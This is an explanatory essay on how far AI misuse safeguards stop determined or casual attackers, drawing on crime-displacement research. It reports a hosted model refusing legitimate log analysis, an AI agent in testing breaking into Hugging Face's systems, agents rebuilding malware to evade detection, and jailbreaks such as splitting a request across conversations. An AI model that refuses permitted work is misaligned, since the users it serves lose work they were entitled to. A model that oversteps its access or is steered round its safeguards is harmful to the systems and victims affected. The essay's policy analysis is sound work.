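# Who AI misuse safeguards actually stop, determined attackers or careless users

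## What is a misuse safeguard, and whom could it stop?

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm, such as by writing ransomware or making a virus more dangerous. AI developers train their models to refuse such requests and run separate software that blocks requests the models might otherwise answer. Critics say these measures hinder honest users while determined attackers get around them, but defenders say that making misuse harder prevents harm even when some attackers get through.

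Both sides can point to events of 2026. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model it could download and run itself. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who accepts that models should refuse some requests, cited the incident in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) as a warning about excessive guardrails. A few weeks later, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) described a study in which Cisco's Talos group examined chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The study found that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed commercial models and easily bypassed their guardrails.

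However, the developer Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards make successful jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) "very costly and high-effort to produce". These claims are compatible, because a safeguard can take a lot of effort to get past and still let through the people it most needs to stop.

### One request, step by step

A company might pay a penetration tester to break into its systems before a criminal does. She might ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write code that exploits a flaw in the company's payroll server.

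Some of the defence is in place before a user types anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model to give answers that human raters approve of, then construct attacks on it and train it to withstand them. This produces refusal in the strict sense, in which the model itself declines. Developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it, so the method lags behind new attacks. In one project, members of the public contributed more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

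Misuse classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check both the request and the answer and can cut the answer off midway. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that the tester attaches can trigger a block even if her own message would not. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

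- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are already open to the public
- benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches

Dual use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of scientists who isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The tester's request is also dual use, and high-risk, so the classifiers should block it. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin.

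The system then sends her request to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking techniques or Opus 5 for biology, and notifies her of the switch. Opus has its own safeguards. If those also block her, she can reword the request or apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a form of verified access that gives looser safeguards to users who have proved who they are and what they do. A small group of vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

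Checks continue after the model answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each response, prompting the model to write a brief assessment of the conversation with a priority score for human review. On Fable 5 this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These figures are measured against the other classifier, so they exclude misuse that both systems missed.

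Even a 1% false positive rate can mean that most flags are wrong when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations, the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 93% of flags would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. That is manageable if flagged conversations go to a review queue, but not if the system bans people automatically.

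When an investigation confirms misuse, Anthropic bans the account and sometimes informs the authorities. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

Developers stack these measures because a trick that fools the model may not fool the classifier, and a trick that fools both may still turn up in the records. Stacking helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests, and only when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as GLM 5.2, run it privately and strip its safeguards. No outside classifier monitors a private copy, and no one can ban its owner. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but Bengio and colleagues note that simple modifications can get round this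 training. Rambhatla, who directs a machine learning laboratory at the University of Waterloo, says in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the leading open-weight models are often not far behind the best closed ones.

### What counts as a failure

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, as when a biology classifier flags a patient's question about a blood test. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, such as one where someone asks for help with a step towards a weapon by describing it as ordinary drug research.

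The tester's blocked request is a false positive by the definition above, because she meant no harm. But Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it is supposed to cover. Exploit-writing is inside that scope, so Anthropic would not count her request as one. A developer can therefore report a low rate of false positives and still turn away many honest professionals.

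People use jailbreaks to cause false negatives deliberately. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to start a car without its key and asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch. Neither question looks very suspicious on its own. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works on most harmful requests in a domain.

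How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An attacker who jailbroke a model into finding the flaw just before then would have gained something no other tool could provide. The same output today would provide no uplift, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

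This was a live question in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. In one instance they obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same task on other models, and every one it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The safeguard had failed, but on Anthropic's evidence an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the failure. (Anthropic was of course defending its own product.)

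### Four kinds of people

The people who encounter these measures fall roughly into four groups. Honest users intend no harm, and they include professionals, like the tester, whose work resembles an attacker's. Casual misusers would misuse a model if it were easy but have little plan, skill or persistence, such as a pupil who would quite like to knock the school website offline and asks a model how to do it to see what happens. The other two groups are unskilled and skilled determined attackers, who have a fixed harmful aim and will spend time or money to get past an obstacle.

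Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes determined attackers with different levels of skill. A skilled espionage operation with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A less skilled attacker, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, targeted European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as a low-level activist who reached the standard of a serious group with AI's help. That may understate the hacktivist's own ability, since they also built a custom scanner to find exposed API keys, the credentials that let software use a paying customer's account. Casual misusers barely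 feature, as would be expected in a collection of the most notable cases.

Persistence and skill are different traits, though for most of history a person needed persistence to acquire skill. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that murderous doctors are rare because long medical training also instils a moral code. AI can give someone the ability without the training. There is some support for this in the banned accounts. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that technical skill correlated with the other parts of the score at only r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring r suggests that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in those other parts. However, the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it may have missed the most skilled attackers.

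Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores expertise in hacking separately from expertise in manipulating language models. An experienced hacker may be bad at jailbreaking, while a hobbyist who is very good at it may not know how to use the exploit the model produces.

None of these traits is visible in a single request. The tester and someone stealing payroll data could type the same words, and Anthropic concedes that the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Asking the user does not settle this because, as CTech points out, a provider cannot take claims of authorisation at face value. Intent is also an imperfect guide to danger. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who, while playing with a coding tool, accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself.

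An account's history gives a classifier more information, and Anthropic says it now factors "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus models. But the account may not belong to the person using it. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys and mixed the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic.

### Five things that "stopping" can mean

When a safeguard blocks someone who means harm, that person may give up, lose only some time, get a worse answer, go elsewhere, or get caught by the developer. People on both sides of the dispute use "stop" for any of these outcomes, which differ greatly.

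The best outcome is for the person to abandon the plan, but it is also the hardest to observe. The developer sees only that the requests stop, which also happens when the person takes the plan to an open-weight model.

Slowing an attacker down only postpones misuse unless someone uses the time to detect the attack. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and that its goal was to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

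Fallback provides a worse answer, and its value as a safeguard is the difference in uplift between the two models. That difference could be most of what an attacker wanted when looking for flaws that only the strongest models can find, but it was zero for the exploit in the Amazon case.

A ban closes an account, but its owner can try elsewhere. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Along the way, the criminal stole production API keys from an AI vendor, used them to keep attacking that vendor and others, and targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The safeguards around the unreleased model held, but the attacks continued with models that were easier to reach. Criminologists call this kind of move displacement. They were debating how often it happens, and whether blocking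 one crime can also reduce others nearby, long before people could misuse chatbots.

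## Does crime move elsewhere when an opportunity is blocked?

Many criminologists used to think that crime must move elsewhere. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) described the conventional view at the time, which was that physical obstacles only suppress the impulse to offend, and that it then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. On this view, social measures such as creating jobs and reviving communities work much better. The claim that a blocked attacker will just use another AI model is a version of the same argument.

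Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist, thought this gave too little weight to opportunity. He became a leading advocate of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the settings where it happens. His 1983 definition, quoted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, covers lasting changes to a setting that reduce the chances to offend and make offending look riskier to many kinds of offender. Perceived risk matters because offenders often misjudge how far a measure reaches.

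### Changing the situation rather than the person

Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, set out the model of the offender behind situational prevention. In this model, people commit crimes to satisfy ordinary desires, such as those for money or excitement, and they prefer to do so with as little risk and effort as possible. The decision to turn to crime grows out of a person's upbringing, needs and way of life, and outsiders find it hard to change. The decision to commit a particular crime depends on how hard it looks at the scene, how great the risk seems and what there is to gain. Situational prevention takes the wish to offend as given and tries to influence this second decision, for example with a steering-column lock that makes a car slower to steal.

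Richard Wortley, another researcher in the field, objected that situations can also create the wish to offend. Crowding and noise can provoke aggression, friends can put pressure on someone to join in, and a shoplifter may reason that the shop has insurance and so nobody gets hurt. Cornish and Clarke accepted part of this criticism and expanded Clarke's earlier list of 16 techniques to 25. The new list has five categories, according to Evidence-Based Policing:

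- raising the effort, as with steering-column locks or protective screens in post offices
- raising the risk, as with cameras in car parks
- cutting the reward, as when a landlord replaces coin-fed gas meters, which burglars break open, with billed ones
- cutting provocation, as by reducing crowding or noise
- removing excuses, as with a notice that makes a rule hard to overlook

AI misuse safeguards belong mostly to the first three. Refusals and classifiers raise the effort, monitoring and bans raise the risk, and a weaker fallback model cuts the reward. Cornish and Clarke doubted that the last two would do much against "predatory" offenders, who have settled any moral doubts before they reach the scene. They expected them to work mainly on beginners and people with scruples, whose readiness to offend is provisional. Their argument was theoretical, and they conceded that it can be hard to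 tell why a technique worked, since the same notice might remind one person of a moral rule and warn another that someone is watching.

### How offending can move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 13*, part of a manual for crime analysts, uses burglary to illustrate five forms of displacement. If a block of flats improves its security, a burglar might switch to another building (spatial displacement), come in the evening instead of the day (temporal), turn from flats to houses (target), pick locks instead of looking for unlocked doors (tactical), or give up burglary for another kind of theft (crime type).

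The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth form of displacement in 1990, in which a different person takes up the opportunity. CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, found one example in a literature review. After the port of Rotterdam introduced new security measures, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or handing over access cards. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls this replacement, and uses "displacement" only for changes made by the same offender. The distinction matters less to a victim than to someone assessing whether a measure changed anyone's behaviour.

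Barr and Pease also pointed out that displacement can leave society better off. *Displacement* (Andresen 2010) explains that most people would rather suffer a minor crime than a serious one, so a shift from serious crimes to minor ones is a gain even if every offender carries on. Such benign displacement also includes shifts that spread crime over many victims instead of the same few, or that move it away from children and the elderly. Malign displacement makes matters worse, as when car thieves turn to armed robbery. An attacker's move from a strong AI model to a weak one would be benign in this sense, but a move to a private model that no one can monitor might not be.

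Andresen lists four assumptions, taken from the criminologist Steven Lab, that must all hold for displacement to be total. Offenders must need to commit a certain amount of crime regardless of the risk or effort, much as a diabetic needs insulin at any price. They must be willing to change their place, time, target or method. They must respond rationally to the new obstacle, and suitable alternatives must exist. Andresen notes that the assumption of rationality undercuts the conclusion, because an offender who responds to risk by moving should also stop if the risk is high enough.

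Clarke and Weisburd predict in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that the amount of displacement depends on whether another crime offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. For AI, this implies that displacement should be greatest where the next-best model is nearly as useful and nearly as easy to reach.

### Benefits that spread

Clarke and Weisburd argued in 1994 that researchers' worry about displacement had led them to overlook its opposite, in which crime also falls among targets that the measure doesn't cover. In their clearest example, a bus company in the north of England fitted live cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras to another three. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the first arrests were widely publicized. Barry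 Poyner, who evaluated the scheme, concluded that the children knew the cameras could identify them but did not know which buses had cameras.

Clarke and Weisburd used the term "diffusion of benefits" for a fall in crime beyond the places, people, offences or times that a measure covers. One of the two causes they proposed is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate the risk of arrest because they are unsure how far the measure reaches. When caller ID became available in parts of New Jersey, only 1 to 2% of customers had the device, but callers usually could not tell which ones, and annoying phone calls fell by about 20%.

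The other cause is discouragement, in which the crime no longer seems worth the effort, whatever the risk of arrest. On one British housing estate, burglars broke into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Only homes that had already been burgled were switched to billed meters, but burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it.

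Such cases often have more than one possible explanation. The University of Surrey put a camera on a mast to watch its four car parks, but buildings blocked its view of one. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after, and they fell just as much in the hidden car park. *Step 13* suggests that thieves knew about the camera but not its limitations. But Clarke and Weisburd also report that guards made three arrests as soon as the system started and three more over the next three months. If a few thieves had been targeting all four car parks, their arrests alone could have produced the same pattern.

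Diffusion that rests on a mistaken belief may also fade. Drink-driving in Britain fell steeply after the police introduced the breathalyser, then began to rise again as drivers learned that the police were still unlikely to stop them. Lawrence Sherman, an American criminologist, therefore suggested that police move short crackdowns around at random, so that offenders never know the real risk. Some AI safeguards could probably hide that risk better than others. A user who is refused can reword the request and learn within minutes what the safeguard covers, but monitoring after an answer reveals much less.

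### Measuring how much moved

A fall in crime near a protected area could be diffusion, or crime could be falling everywhere. To tell them apart, researchers need a control area that the measure should not affect. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient, which compares a target area A, a nearby area B and a control area C:

weighted displacement quotient = (change in B/C) / (change in A/C)

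Suppose A had 200 burglaries in the year before a new measure and 120 in the year after, while C stayed at 1,000. A/C falls from 0.20 to 0.12, a change of -0.08. If burglaries in B rise from 100 to 120, B/C rises by 0.02. The quotient is 0.02 divided by -0.08, or -0.25, which means that a quarter of the reduction in A moved to B. With 80 fewer burglaries in A and 20 more in B, the net reduction is 60.

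If burglaries in B instead fall from 100 to 95, B/C changes by -0.005 and the quotient is about +0.06, a small diffusion of benefits. A quotient of -1 means that B gained as many crimes as A lost, and anything below -1 means that the measure made matters worse overall.

Changes in the control area can reverse the result. Suppose burglary falls to 95 in B but also falls in C, from 1,000 to 900. Burglary has then fallen proportionally less in B than in C, and the quotient is about -0.08, which indicates displacement. An analyst who looked only at B would have mistaken this for diffusion.

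The quotient measures only what happens inside the areas the analyst has drawn. If the 20 displaced burglaries happen across town instead of in B, the quotient is zero. If they happen in the control area, C rises to 1,020 and the quotient becomes about +0.02, so real displacement looks like slight diffusion. Conversely, Clarke and Weisburd warn that when benefits spread into a control area, the difference between it and the target area shrinks, and a successful measure can look useless.

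Displacement is also hard to detect when crime counts are small. Andresen imagines nine neighbourhoods in a square, with ten crimes per period in the middle one and five in each of the others. A new measure halves crime in the middle, but all five prevented crimes move, each to a different surrounding neighbourhood. Those five neighbourhoods go only from five crimes to six, and if crimes occur at random, a count that averages five will often vary by two or more anyway. Adding up all eight surrounding neighbourhoods does not help, because their total rises only from 40 to 45, and random variation in a total of 40 is typically about six.

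Displacement is even harder to detect when offenders switch to a variety of other crimes. Clarke and Weisburd quote Pease's warning that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable". Andresen concludes that measurements of displacement are probably too low. When a study finds no displacement, there may have been none, or the study may have missed it.

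### A study built to look for displacement

Most researchers checked for displacement only after they had measured whether a policing scheme worked in its target area. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes an attempt to make displacement the main subject. In Jersey City, New Jersey, the researchers chose one small area with a lot of prostitution, around Cornelison Avenue, and another with a lot of drug dealing and violence, around Storms Avenue. They looked for crimes that people commit for money because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue. They also planned to study a burglary site but dropped it because the crime control measures there were inconsistent.

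The researchers drew two catchment areas around each target, one immediately next to it and one further out. The police then concentrated on the targets. On Cornelison Avenue, two full-time officers patrolled, undercover officers ran seven operations against clients, and a fence went up around a problematic patch of woodland. Community groups offered the women social services and drug treatment. On Storms Avenue, a nine-officer narcotics team worked where there had been two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. The catchment areas got no extra policing, and project officers had to justify any arrests they made there.

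Twelve trained observers watched street blocks for 20 minutes at a time before, during and after the intervention, making more than 6,000 observations. On Cornelison Avenue, prostitution fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three events per observation to one. It also fell in both catchment areas, by 38% to 64% after the researchers adjusted for citywide trends. Drug activity on Storms Avenue fell by 55% in the first month. The adjusted falls in its catchment areas ranged from 33% to 80%, but they were not statistically significant at the 5% level because there had been so little drug activity there to begin with. Disorder, such as loud disputes and public drinking, fell significantly in the Storms Avenue target area and both of its catchment areas.

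The team also interviewed 98 people arrested in the target areas. Only three prostitutes and six drug offenders said they had moved their activities elsewhere. Most offenders lived near where they worked and knew the area. Dealers said moving onto someone else's turf could get them killed. They were also unsure how long the crackdown would last or how far it extended, which fits the idea that uncertainty spreads benefits.

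This is better evidence than most, but displacement could still have gone unnoticed in several ways. The interviews covered people whom police had caught in the target areas, so they would tend to miss anyone who had already left. Andresen objects that the researchers asked only whether crime moved nearby, when the next-best location might be across town. The study also had no separate comparison site, so the researchers had to use citywide emergency calls to estimate what would have happened without the police operation.

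Changes of method are a bigger problem. Weisburd and colleagues found that offenders in the target areas often adapted how they worked. Some prostitutes arranged meetings with clients in advance to stay off the streets, which street observers would have recorded as less prostitution. The researchers argue that such changes may still benefit the public because they reduce street crime and probably total offending. That is plausible, but street observations alone cannot show how much prostitution stopped and how much moved indoors.

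Nearby crime may have fallen partly because police took some offenders off the streets for long periods. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that these people had also been committing crimes in the catchment areas. Their fieldwork also found signs that other offenders chose to stop, including a "non-trivial number" of prostitutes.

The reasons offenders gave for staying put also limit how far the result applies to AI. Someone who switches chatbots does not have to fear a rival dealer or learn an unfamiliar neighbourhood. They may still prefer tools they know, but that is a weaker reason to stay.

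### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which included more than 570 checks for displacement or diffusion. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The percentages don't refer to studies, because one study could check for several forms of displacement in several places. In the 13 studies with suitable data, spatial displacement, where it occurred, was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

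The reviewers could not establish why crime had changed in each case. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two people independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise in crime nearby might meet that standard and still have another cause. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by form:

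| Form | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Crime type | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion nearly tie in the bottom row because of the spatial checks, which make up nearly half the total and are the only form in which diffusion was more common. Across the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. This matters for AI safeguards because switching to another model is more like changing a tool or a target than moving to another street. However, some of these numbers are small, and researchers may have checked for the less common forms mainly where they already suspected them.

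Earlier reviews also concluded that displacement is usually partial, although their results can sound more reassuring than they are. In 1993, John Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. A year later, René Hesseling found none in 40% of 55 studies, so the other 60% reported at least some. A later evaluation of a British neighbourhood renewal programme covered 383 zones bordering the areas that received help, and found spatial diffusion in 23% of them, displacement in 2% and no sign of either in the rest.

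CREST's more recent review covered studies published up to March 2021 and included police patrols as well as physical security. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some. This isn't comparable with Guerette and Bowers's figure, which is about half as large, because CREST counted studies and they counted individual checks. A study that found displacement in one of five checks would count as one positive result in CREST's review, but as one positive and four negative results in theirs.

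CREST also found signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it (91%), and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is shaky because less than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may have been more inclined to report on diffusion when they had found some. More studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30). CREST also warns that the designs of many of the studies make it difficult to tell what caused the changes.

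Of the 38 studies that found displacement, 28 found that crime moved to another place. CREST reports that researchers know far less about changes of time, target, method, crime type or offender, and calls this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and tactics matters a great deal. The reviews are therefore good evidence against the old assumption that blocked crime always reappears in full, but a much weaker basis for predicting what a particular attacker will do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals to carry on more often than opportunists, because career criminals are more motivated and more willing to learn new skills.

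## Which offenders give up, and which find another way?

An average displacement rate combines people who drop a plan at the first obstacle with people who never stop trying. One of the best-known cases in this field suggests that even people with the strongest motives sometimes give up.

### When British gas became less poisonous

In 1958 about half the people who killed themselves in England and Wales used domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers removed the carbon monoxide over the next two decades. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35%, while suicide kept rising in most other European countries.

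They studied suicide because of what it might imply about crime. Few acts seem to have a deeper motive. If removing one opportunity could prevent suicides, they argued, removing opportunities should also prevent crimes, which people mostly commit for weaker reasons.

The argument depends on how many people switched to another method. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for 1958 and 1977. The 1963 split below is approximate because it comes from their rounded figure of 40% for gas.

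| Year | Domestic gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | about 3,690 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Most people who would have used gas apparently did not switch to another method. Suicides by other methods rose by 1,275 between 1958 and 1977, nearly half the fall in gas suicides, but most of that increase came before most of the fall. About 770 of it came before 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only about 350. From 1963 to 1975, when almost all the remaining gas suicides disappeared, suicides by other methods rose by only about 260, or one for every nine fewer gas suicides.

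The main objection is that overall suicide rates did not fall in Scotland and the Netherlands, which also made their gas safer. Lester reports that Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that rising suicide in both countries had hidden the effect of safer gas. His own reanalysis supported them for Scotland, where he found no apparent switching to other methods, but in the Netherlands suicides by other methods increased as gas suicides fell. In the United States, men may have switched to a method that was becoming more widely available, while women apparently did not.

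Clarke and Mayhew argued that a person must have access to a method that is "neither too difficult nor repugnant". Other methods existed, but many people evidently did not see them as substitutes. Time probably matters too. Lester, discussing another change that made a method slower, points out that delay gives others a chance to intervene and the person a chance to change their mind.

The gas case is better evidence about people in a crisis than about people who offend for profit, which limits what it implies about AI misuse. Even an extremely strong motive can pass within hours, but an extortionist who fails today will probably still want money next week.

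### Locks on some cars or on all of them

Britain and West Germany both used steering-column locks to reduce car theft, but West Germany fitted them to old cars as well as new ones. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compared the results over about three decades.

West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and on those already in use by the end of June 1962. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. Webb explains that the 63% fall for cars given in some older accounts is wrong because the 1960 count included motorcycles and the 1963 count left them out. The theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles continued to fall through the 1970s, even as thefts from inside them increased greatly.

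British manufacturers agreed to fit locks to new models from 1970 and to all new cars from 1971, but the agreement did not cover cars already on the road. In 1973 vehicle thefts were 42% higher than in 1969. The locks protected new cars, which fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in the study sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled over the same period, apparently because thieves moved on to cars without locks.

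Partial coverage does little because a thief can keep trying cars until one has no lock. In 1973, 37% of cars in London had the locks, so a thief who tried cars at random would need to try about 1.6 (1/0.63) on average to find one without. At the 81% coverage that researchers expected by 1980, the average would be about 5.3 (1/0.19), and at 99% it would be 100. Going from no coverage to 37% adds less than one car to the search, while going from 81% to 99% adds almost 95. Real thieves need fewer tries because they can recognise old models on sight, and people looking for an AI model with safeguards they can strip can also choose a target instead of trying models at random.

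Bad locks, as well as the difference in coverage, may have contributed to Britain's disappointing results compared with West Germany's. West Germany had a central facility that tested lock designs, while Britain did not. In a 1971 report, London's Metropolitan Police claimed that traffic officers could get past many of the British locks when they moved illegally parked cars.

West Germany may also have had displacement. By 1980 mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70% of its vehicle thefts, compared with no more than 11% in Britain and the United States. The steering-lock rules exempted the slowest mopeds, and a thief can wheel or carry away a light machine even with its steering locked. Webb therefore can't tell whether thieves had moved from cars to mopeds or whether the locks were ineffective on two-wheelers.

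Moped and motorcycle theft fell steeply in the 1980s after West Germany introduced a helmet law, presumably because someone who takes a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet with them. If these thieves had been determined to steal a vehicle of some kind, car theft should have risen, but Webb found no sign that it did. He suggests that protecting nearly every car at once had already destroyed a culture of car theft among young people.

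Britain's position improved as older cars were scrapped. Between 1980 and 1990 vehicle theft still rose by about a fifth, from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, but the rate of theft from vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen cars was also never recovered. Joyriders usually abandon a car, so its owner gets it back, while professionals sell it or break it up for parts. Webb therefore concludes that the locks worked better against casual thieves than against determined ones. This is reasonable, though some owners of the missing cars had faked the theft for the insurance.

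### Hijackers who chose other attacks

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings followed, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But a count of hijackings alone can't show whether attackers switched to other methods.

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that terrorist groups behave somewhat like firms and switch to similar attacks when one kind becomes more costly. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several series together from their own past values. In simplified form, it has an equation like this for each type of attack:

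attacks this quarter = constant + effects of recent attacks of every type + effects of policies in force + random error

If a policy is estimated to reduce hijackings but increase kidnappings, that would suggest attackers are switching from one to the other. Enders and Sandler found this pattern. After metal detectors arrived, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages increased. Incidents involving diplomats also fell, so the detectors seem to have displaced some attacks and prevented others.

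The shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have made terrorism more deadly. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that it may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. Counting only the number of attacks would make this look like an improvement.

The evidence is weaker than the model suggests. The data are counts of attacks, so they can't show that a group which would have hijacked a plane kidnapped someone instead. Another change around 1973 could also have increased kidnappings. Other studies don't help much. Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016) describes a systematic review that started with more than 20,000 documents on terrorism and found only seven studies good enough to include. According to a summary from Public Safety Canada, metal detectors do reduce hijackings, but displacement to other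 attacks is only a possibility.

### A drug market that recovered

Methamphetamine producers have often relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are hard to make without a large industrial plant. Because pseudoephedrine is also a common decongestant, the US government has repeatedly tried to keep these ingredients from drug producers while leaving them available to people with colds.

The most dramatic attempt came in mid-1995, when the government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine's ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Many of these users must have been dependent on the drug, so even people who badly wanted it could not always get it.

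But prices returned to their earlier level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions approached their old levels within 18 months. There was no evidence that violent or property crime fell substantially, even during the shortage.

Researchers disagree about the jump in price. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) examined an earlier study of the same shock and found no price increase in 1995 in federal data. Other data did support a fall in use. In San Diego, for example, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The fall in use therefore seems better established than the jump in price.

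Reuter and Caulkins also objected to judging such controls by their peak effect. If a measure halves admissions at once and the effect then fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, it prevents the equivalent of four and a half months of admissions in total. If the rule stays in place after that, it continues to burden shops and patients without reducing admissions.

The 1995 shock was unusually large. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states took the more modest step of restricting shop sales of cold medicines containing the ingredients. Customers had to show identification, and shops had to limit purchases, keep a log and store the products out of reach. Because states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare changes in states that had just introduced a law with changes elsewhere in the same months.

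The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%, with the largest reduction among small ones. But the researchers found no evidence of higher prices, lower purity or less use. They estimated almost no change in positive workplace drug tests, with a change of more than 10% unlikely. They think supplies from elsewhere, particularly Mexico, filled the gap.

Many small producers probably gave up, and their neighbours benefited from fewer fires and less toxic waste. But drug use stayed the same, because those producers had supplied only a minority of the market and larger ones could replace them. An AI safeguard could fail in the same way if it stopped many amateurs but left a few organised groups able to do the same damage.

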